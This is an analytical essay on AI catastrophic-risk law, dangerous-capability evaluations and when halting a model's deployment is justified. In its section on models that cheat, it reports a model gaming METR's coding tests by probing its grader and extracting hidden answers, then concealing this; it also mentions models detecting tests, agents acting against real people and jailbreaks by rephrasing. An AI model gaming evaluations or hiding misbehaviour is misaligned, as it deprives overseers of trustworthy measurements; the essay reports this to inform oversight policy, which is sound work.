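If the test is whether the harm would have happened without the model, a model can exceed the 25-point threshold and still not be judged the cause. In the invented trial of the biology model, access to it raised the share of volunteers with a workable plan from 30% to 58%. Suppose a user with a workable plan goes on to start an epidemic. If the model never spoils a plan that would have worked anyway, the chance that this person owed the plan to the model is 28 out of 58, or 48%. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant has to show that something was more likely than not the cause, so 48%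 would fall just short.

The state texts use looser tests. The early version of SB 1047 analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model. The final bill used "caused or materially enabled", and SB 53 uses "materially contribute". Neither defines "materially", but a model that roughly doubles the number of workable plans would probably meet all three tests.

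The original RAISE Act applied a stricter test when the harm came through a person's actions. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this a narrower standard than California's. Read literally, the standard would have excluded the biology model, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic each year does not make a terrorist attack a probable consequence of releasing it. A judge might have read "probable consequence" more broadly. Still, the wording suits a lawsuit over a past attack better than a decision about whether to release a model.

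Definitions of catastrophe also differ on whether to count harm from information that people can already get elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded such harm if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information in sources other than a "covered model", meaning one of the very expensive models to which the bill applied. If a smaller free model gave the same advice as a covered model, harm from the covered model's advice would therefore be excluded. SB 53 excludes information only if it is available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, a category that includes many small models. SB 53, California's present rule, is therefore better protected against the problem described in the previous section, where each new model looks harmless compared with the one before.

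SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" is less protective. One of the Berkeley thresholds is crossed when a model raises novices' performance halfway to that of experts. It is debatable whether such help is "expert-level", and a developer that wanted to release the model would argue that it isn't.

### When a risk is "present"

NIST's term "present" has to mean more than "above zero", but it can't just mean that a system is likely to contribute to a disaster in some way. Over ten years, a popular email program will almost certainly carry a message between people planning a serious attack. Withdrawing it would prevent very little, because the plotters would use another one.

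California and New York legislators tried three standards for how much risk is too much. The early version of SB 1047 set a nearly zero-risk standard, under which a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one. The final bill and the original RAISE Act used "unreasonable risk", which leaves room to consider the benefits and the available precautions. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use "foreseeable and material risk".

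"Material" has no numerical threshold, and which risks count as catastrophic depends on the threshold chosen. If the developer of the biology model sets it at a 1 in 100 chance a year, the model's 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people isn't a catastrophic risk. If the developer sets it at 1 in 10,000, that risk counts, but so does another model's 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that injures 51 people, which averages one injury about every 200 years.

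A definition with a single threshold for harm puts a model that could cause 51 casualties in the same category as one that could cause a million deaths, and no single probability suits both. A better rule would lower the acceptable probability as the possible harm increased.

A workable reading is that a catastrophic risk is "present" if releasing the system would raise the probability of a very large harm by more than a stated threshold, which is lower for larger harms. The email program could be released under this test because, unlike the biology model, it would add almost nothing to that probability.

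NIST's advice makes most sense if people follow the order of the six-step commitment and judge the system without its safeguards first, then the safeguards themselves. Otherwise a developer could install an untested filter, declare that the risk was no longer present, and never check whether the risk had been managed.

### Two cases

Suppose an AI agent, working without human supervision, attacks a regional power company, and the blackout kills 60 people and causes $800 million of property damage. Now suppose a company gives an AI sales agent a revenue target, and the agent learns to lie to pensioners about investments. Over three years it commits 40,000 separate frauds that no human planned, taking an average of $50,000 from each victim, or $2 billion in total.

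We assume that the developer foresaw each outcome clearly enough before release that nobody disputes its probability, and that the 60 deaths are the only casualties.

| Definition | Power company, 60 deaths and $800 million | Pensioners, $2 billion in 40,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | yes, because of the money | yes, if the losses can be added together |
| RAISE Act as passed | no, too small on both counts | yes, if the losses can be added together |
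| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | yes, because of the deaths | no, because there is no single incident |
| EU AI Act | probably, as disruption of a critical sector | possibly, because of the model's reach |
| OpenAI's framework | no, far too small | no, far too small |

Under New York's original act, the frauds met the definition and the attack on the power company didn't, so the developer would have had to withhold only the fraudulent agent. The amendments reversed that classification and removed the duty to withhold, so the developer could release both agents, though a large company would have to publish a summary of its assessment of the attack.

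Small changes to the facts can also affect whether the blackout qualifies. It would have met the original act's threshold of 100 if it had seriously injured another 40 people. Another $300 million in investor losses on the power company's shares would leave the damage at $800 million under the amended act, which does not count lost share value.

Whether a law applies to an attack can depend more on who controls the attack than on its size. If human hackers directed every step of an attack on a power grid and the model only gave them precise instructions, SB 1047 would have applied, because it covered such instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53, California's present law, would not apply even if the blackout killed 60,000 people, unless the model also evaded someone's control, because it counts expert help only for weapons of mass destruction.

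That gap is hard to defend. The requirement of a single incident is easier to justify, because complaints could alert the company after the first 1,000 frauds, and switching the agent off would then protect the other 39,000 people. NIST's ground of realised harm is meant for slow harm of this kind, though it depends on somebody adding up the complaints.

A lawyer might also argue that the sales agent's three years of lying were one incident. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act defines "incident".

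### The reply from vague legal standards

A common answer to these problems is that the law has always used vague words. Drivers must take reasonable care, and juries decide whether they did, even though no statute lists everything a careful driver does. Zvi makes this point about the vetoed bill in *Guide to SB 1047*, noting that its standard of "reasonable care" was the default in common law and did not oblige developers to prevent all harm.

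SB 1047 also gave courts four factors they could consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers is the weakest factor, because a careless plan looks reasonable if every rival's plan is just as bad.

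This answers the objection that nobody can apply a standard without a number, but it works less well for a decision to halt deployment. A jury judges a driver after the crash, when it knows what happened, and thousands of earlier cases have given "reasonable care" a fairly settled meaning. A judge deciding whether to block the biology model would have to rule before any harm had occurred, with no earlier cases about similar models.

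New York's amendments made the law more precise mainly by changing what developers must do. Hochul had asked for more specific duties, and the new ones are more specific, since anyone can check whether a company has published a report or filed a form on time. But the danger is no better defined, because "foreseeable and material" is as vague as "unreasonable".

A vague definition of catastrophe is enough to decide extreme cases. Two sensible people using different definitions would agree that catastrophic risk justifies halting a model that reliably helps novices make a pandemic virus, but not a translation app. They could easily disagree about a model that helped novices in only some trials. A more precise definition would settle only part of that disagreement, because they would also need to know what the model could actually do.

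## Whether tests can show that a catastrophic risk is present

Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, but a test produces a score, and a score is not a risk. A model that answers 90% of a virologist's exam questions correctly has hurt nobody, and it may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. A high score leads to a catastrophe only if all of these are true:

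- The model has the dangerous ability in real conditions as well as in the test.
- Someone would use the ability to cause harm, or the model would act on it unprompted.
- The developer's safeguards would fail.
- No other barrier would stop the harm, such as the difficulty of getting materials or the target's own defences.

The risk is roughly the product of these probabilities. If safeguards stopped nine attackers in ten, for example, the biology model's 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing an epidemic would fall to 1 in 10,000, the highest chance its developer will accept.

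Testers can learn a lot about some of these conditions and almost nothing about others:

| Condition | How people test it | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | exam questions, trials with novices, simulated attacks | how well the ability carries over to real conditions |
| Someone would use it | no test of a model can measure this | how many people want to, and how hard they would try |
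| The model would act on it | experiments that tempt it to misbehave, monitoring inside the company | misbehaviour that the model has learned to hide |
| Safeguards would fail | experts try to get past them | attacks that nobody has tried |
| No other barrier would stop the harm | a few laboratory trials and simulated networks | access to materials, alert defenders |

A good test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but someone still has to estimate the other factors that determine the risk before calling it catastrophic. Capability thresholds let a developer postpone that estimate.

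Tests of safeguards are mainly good for finding flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. They first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, the resulting attack worked about half the time. If the experts had stopped after their first analysis, they would have reported the flaws as harmless.

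Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 rewordings has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

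### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

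The participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose. The main outcome was whether a person completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

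Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

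After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success somewhat less likely, or more than twice as likely. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

These results do not show that the models had a dangerous effect, because the interval includes the possibility of no effect. But too few people finished to rule out a dangerous effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main sequence. With the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

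The trial provides some evidence about the 25-point threshold that the Berkeley researchers proposed. A rough calculation from the numbers of people who finished gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7. That rules out a 25-point rise for these people, tasks and models, but it is too imprecise to test a stricter limit, such as the 2.5 points in the biology developer's risk calculation.

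It also exposes a weakness in measuring uplift in percentage points. Suppose 1% of would-be attackers succeed with the internet alone, and a model makes success 2.62 times as likely. The success rate rises by only 1.62 points, far below the Berkeley threshold, but the number of successful attacks more than doubles. When success is rare, developers need to look at the ratio between the success rates as well as the difference.

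The trial could understate how useful AI would be to a real attacker. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5, the most recent OpenAI model in the trial, for only about the last two weeks. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Someone with more practice or a newer model might have got much better help.

Other features could make the danger look greater than it is. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, and they never asked participants to combine the tasks into one complete project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still difficult to assess how much material barriers hold attackers back.

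Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be an appropriate estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The researchers were partly independent of the AI industry. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began.

The trial is more useful as evidence that exam-style tests can overstate risk. Leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet even participants with access to AI found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and a novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A developer who relied on exam scores alone might halt a model that makes little difference in a laboratory. In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, so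 they released their models with extra safeguards rather than halting them.

### Simulated cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically because real attacks also happen on computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to do this.

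AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial equipment.

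AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. But even three successes show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack without human help.

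The simulations leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. No security staff are watching, the network has no defensive software, and the model loses nothing by setting off an alert. On a bank's network, an intruder who triggered an alarm might lose access within minutes. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

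The lack of defenders in a simulation matters more for some targets than for others. Kapoor and Narayanan warned that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks, so a simulation without defenders may be a fairly good guide to some of them. But taking over one small network falls far short of causing a billion dollars of damage. To estimate the risk of damage on that scale, evaluators would need to know how many weak networks an attacker could reach, what those networks control and how quickly their owners could recover.

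The institute also told Mythos Preview to attack, so the results are evidence of what the model could do for a criminal, but little evidence of whether it would attack anyone unprompted.

Sceptics have argued that people should worry less about Mythos because, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is good evidence that such an ability doesn't lead straight to disaster. But as with the biology model, a short record without a disaster is poor evidence against a smaller risk.

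AISI plans to add active defenders to future simulations. Greater realism also brings risks, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had tightened its controls enough to resume most testing by 1 October 2026.

### Models that cheat

Testers can have trouble measuring even the ability itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. A model with a time horizon of two hours would complete about half the tasks that take a human two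 hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal information about the tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these runs:

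| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and none of the three methods is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for software it never wrote, although a security expert would want to know that it can find and exploit such loopholes. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

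METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That judgement may well be sound, but a company that halted or released a model on this basis would be relying on expert opinion rather than a measurement of the model.

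The cheating also gave METR some reassurance, because OpenAI had noticed the model misbehaving and concealing what it had done, and had told METR about incidents inside the company. METR thought this made it more likely that OpenAI would catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power.

If a future model seems to behave better, it might have stopped misbehaving or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR believes that traditional testing before release cannot determine which, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

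### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

A single genuine success shows that a model has an ability. A failure might mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers prompted it poorly, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. If a model can carry out an attack in 10% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time.

Testers often limit models deliberately. To compare models over time, AISI allows each one only 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per task in its main set of cyber tests. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In the simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects scores would keep rising beyond that. A criminal with enough money could let the model run for longer.

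Finding an ability can be stronger evidence than failing to find it. Suppose the developer of the biology model thinks, before testing, that there is a 50% chance that the model can help novices make the virus. Its testers would detect the ability 70% of the time if the model had it, and would wrongly report it 2% of the time if the model didn't. A positive result would raise the developer's estimate to 97%, but a negative result would lower it only to 23%.

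If a model with the ability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic each year, and there is a 23% chance that this model has the ability, the yearly risk is about 1 in 4,300. That is more than twice the company's limit, even though the testers found nothing.

Better tests make a negative result much more informative. If testers would detect the ability 95% of the time when it is present, finding nothing would lower the chance that the model has it to about 5%, and the yearly risk to about 1 in 20,000. The company could then release the model within its limit. But testers rarely know their detection rate. They could estimate it by training a harmless ability into a model, hiding it, and measuring how often a separate team finds it.

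Negative results also go out of date. In April 2026, no model had completed Cooling Tower, but a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in May. The newer version may have been more capable, or the earlier one may have failed by chance. Either way, a developer who relied on the April result would have been wrong about the next version of its own model within weeks.

Positive results can mislead too, as METR's trouble with cheating shows. A tester who reports a success should check how the model achieved it, which is usually possible because there is a record of what the model did. When a test finds nothing, there is no similar record of the prompts and tools that nobody tried.

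### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing and have the best access to early versions of a model, its training data, and what it does inside the company. But they gain from a favourable result, and outsiders cannot check all the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

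Outside testers have therefore worked mostly with what developers choose to give them. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Their tests of GPT-5 covered long unsupervised tasks, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, among other things.

Governments have expert testers but not always the power to get them access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

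Anthropic had already kept a model from British testers. In September, AISI cited Anthropic as saying that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but cautioned that a country that relies on others' technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

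Independent evaluators face restrictions on what they can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Similar conditions applied to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers shared their most capable internal models with METR, then had to approve any confidential information METR disclosed.

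Outside tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version just before release is too late for dangers that arise during development, such as the summer's attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning the model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer the service, but its argument about timing is sound.

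Anthropic began to give METR this kind of access in October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels that the company is developing:

| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | information for one limited investigation | only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Wider | more information | their findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions | none named |
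| Employee-like | roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | much the same as at the wider level | METR |

Six METR employees have office space and company computers at Anthropic, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what was redacted. This is much better than an agreement that lets a developer block a conclusion. But SecureBio, the nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, has only the narrow level of access, at least until it finishes that review.

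OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with four evaluators. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

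Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall short of that promise. Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

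In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees. None of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

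The companies also choose their evaluators, some of which do other business with them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie in an open letter. An evaluator that expects to sell other services to a developer has a reason to avoid recommending a halt.

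Even a fully independent evaluator with complete access could not assess all of the risk. METR's staff can't learn from Anthropic's systems how many people want to start an epidemic, or whether a particular hospital would notice an intruder on its network.

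## Who must prove what, and what a mistaken halt costs

Tests will often leave people unsure whether a model is dangerous. Somebody still has to decide whether to release it, and they may mistakenly halt a model that is safe enough or release one that is not. No rule avoids both mistakes, so the choice of who must prove what depends largely on how often each would happen and how serious it would be.

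### Proof of danger and proof of safety

Under a proof-of-danger rule, a developer halts deployment only when someone has shown that the system is dangerous. Under a proof-of-safety rule, the developer releases the system only after ruling the danger out. The two rules lead to opposite decisions only when the evidence is unclear.

Suppose 100 companies each build a biology model, and 50 of the models can help novices make a virus. If testers are as reliable as those in the previous section's example and catch 70% of dangerous models, they will find 35 of the 50 and wrongly flag one safe model. The other 64 models will pass, but 15 of those, or 23%, are dangerous.

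A proof-of-danger rule would lead to one mistaken halt and 15 mistaken releases. A proof-of-safety rule would probably stop all 100 models, because a 23% chance that a model has the ability is much too high to rule it out. Stopping them all would prevent every mistaken release but cause 50 mistaken halts. With more accurate tests, the choice of rule would matter much less.

The burden of proof also affects how carefully developers test. If a halt requires proof of danger, a company that tests carelessly may find nothing and release its model, whereas a company that must prove safety needs good tests first. Developers also hold most of the evidence, which is another reason to put the burden on them. But no developer can rule out every danger, so a workable rule requiring proof of safety has to specify the danger and how small its probability must be.

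The NIST sentence combines parts of each rule. A developer stops when catastrophic risks are "present", which suggests that somebody must first find them. It resumes when it can sufficiently manage those risks, so the developer has to show that it can. The early version of California's SB 1047 was closer to a pure proof-of-safety rule, since its test was whether a developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability.

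### The precautionary safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used before, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time set tiers of protection called AI Safety Levels. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

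Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to such weapons. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model crossed the threshold for Level 3 protections, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them. In effect, it required proof of safety before relying on the weaker protections.

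The new protections included filters that scan requests and answers in real time to block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic paid people to report ways around the filters, and it made the model's weights harder to steal by limiting outgoing data and requiring two people to approve certain actions. The filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked innocent requests, though organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions. The company could also remove the protections if it later found them unnecessary, so a mistaken precaution of this kind does fairly little harm and is easy to reverse.

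OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT Agent. It treated the product as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which under its framework means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI admits that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and calls the rating precautionary.

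The test results were mixed. SecureBio gave the agent ten very difficult biology questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but found errors that could set a partly experienced person back by months.

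OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement might look minor, but several together could take a model across it. This reasoning is a sensible answer to the problem of comparing each model only with the one before it.

An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such safeguards. OpenAI gave the main reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the precautionary rating as an example for other developers.

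Both companies released their products with extra safeguards instead of halting. These cases are evidence that developers will act on suspicion when the burden is manageable, but not that they would withhold a finished product on the same suspicion.

### When a halt pays for itself

A halt is worth its cost if

p × r × N × V > C

where p is the probability of a catastrophe if the developer releases the system, r is the share of that risk the halt removes, N is the number of deaths, V is the value of a life in dollars, and C is the value of the benefits that people lose. Dividing both sides by r × N × V gives the break-even probability, above which the halt pays.

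These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real system. The halt costs $5 billion in lost benefits and removes half the risk. A life is worth $13 million, more than the rough $10 million Filan used in his interview with Weil.

A catastrophe that kills 10,000 people would then cost $130 billion. Halving the risk is worth $65 billion times the probability of the catastrophe, so the halt pays if that probability is above $5 billion ÷ $65 billion, or about 7.7%. For a million deaths, the break-even probability is about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,300. For 50 deaths, the halt would save only $325 million even if the accident were certain, so it never pays.

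The result depends heavily on how much of the risk the halt removes:

| Deaths | Halt removes 10% of the risk | Halt removes 50% | Halt removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| 1,000 | never pays | 77% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 100,000 | 3.8% | 0.77% | 0.43% |
| 1 million | 0.38% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

The biology model, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, is only just dangerous enough to justify the cost of a halt. A halt that removed half the risk would save $6.5 billion on average and cost $5 billion.

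Safeguards can be justified on much weaker evidence than a halt. If a filter costs $200 million and removes 90% of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people, it is worth buying when the probability of that catastrophe is above about 1 in 58,500. With the filter working, the biology model's risk falls to 1 in 10,000, and adding a halt would save only $650 million. This reasoning could justify what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, provided that their safeguards worked well. If a filter stopped hardly anyone, the case for a halt would be as strong as before.

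With these inputs, a halt is not worth its cost if the accident it might prevent would kill fewer than about 770 people, however likely that accident is. This is a problem for using low statutory definitions of catastrophe as triggers for a halt. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act start at 51 deaths or serious injuries, and the original RAISE Act started at 100. Their alternative threshold of about $1 billion in damage does little better, since halving a sure $1 billion loss is worth a tenth of what the halt costs. If OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths is taken as 2,000, a halt is worth its cost when the probability of the accident is above 38%.

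A low threshold could still justify a much cheaper halt. If the $5 billion builds up evenly over six months, each day costs about $27 million. If an accident were otherwise certain to kill 50 people, a halt expected to prevent half of those deaths would be worth its cost for about 12 days.

A halt can also lead to deaths, so saying that it "never pays" when 50 people will die is less callous than it may seem. At $13 million a life, $5 billion is worth about 385 lives, and if the lost benefits were medical treatments, that many patients might die. But the calculation ignores fairness and consent. The people who die and the people who benefit may not be the same, and most societies do not let a company kill 50 people because its product helps others. The calculation should therefore not be the only test for a halt, especially when the harm is already happening.

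The formula also leaves out irreversibility. It counts the millionth death the same as the first, although a disaster on that scale might damage a society's ability to recover. If people judged such a disaster ten times worse than its death toll alone suggests, the break-even probability would fall to about 1 in 13,000. The biology developer's own limit of 1 in 10,000 is nearly eight times stricter than the simple calculation requires. That limit makes sense only if the developer gives such a disaster extra weight or expects the halt to do less harm.

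A halt can be much less useful if rivals keep deploying their models. If attackers can get similar help from another company's model, the halt might remove 5% of the risk instead of 50%, and the break-even probability for a million deaths would rise to about 0.8%. But honest users can also switch to the rival, so society would lose less than $5 billion. Most of the loss would fall on the company that halted. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore be more reluctant to stop than it should be.

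The value of a halt also depends on what people learn during it. A developer that waits six months and then releases the same model with the same safeguards has mostly postponed the danger. A halt reduces the risk only if something improves in the meantime, such as the tests, the safeguards or society's defences.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model gives novices real help, in which case the model has a 1% chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. Otherwise it is harmless. The overall probability of such an epidemic is 1 in 2,000, and the expected loss from releasing the model is $6.5 billion. A halt that halved this loss would save $3.25 billion, which is less than the halt would cost.

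But if testers could use the delay to find out for certain whether the model was dangerous, the developer could release it only if it was harmless, avoiding the whole $6.5 billion. Withholding a dangerous model would also mean losing its benefits permanently. Allowing for the 5% chance of that loss, the halt would be worthwhile if the model's total benefits were worth less than $30 billion. So a company that halts to run a decisive test has a better case than one that halts without a plan.

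### The precautionary principle

The break-even calculation needs a probability, but for a new kind of catastrophe there may be no good estimate. Some people therefore turn to the precautionary principle, which environmental law has used for decades. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) compares several forms of it.

The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak form of the precautionary principle, under which governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 is much stricter, stating that where people do not fully understand an activity's potential harms, "the activities should not proceed". Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 also chose a strong form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever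 proposes the activity. Applied to AI, the strong forms would require proof of safety before deployment.

Sunstein accepts the weak form. In an earlier article, *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he called the most cautious versions sensible, because regulators may be right to act before they can establish an incontrovertible link between a chemical and a disease.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because every option carries risks. A drug regulator that waits for more trials protects patients from a bad medicine but lets others die whom a good one would have saved. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. If both choices create a risk of harm, a principle against creating such risks rules out both. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

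Sunstein's objection is a strong one against any rule that would halt an AI system over a slight possibility of harm. It is weaker when one choice risks a catastrophe and the other an ordinary loss, and he went on to propose narrower principles for such cases.

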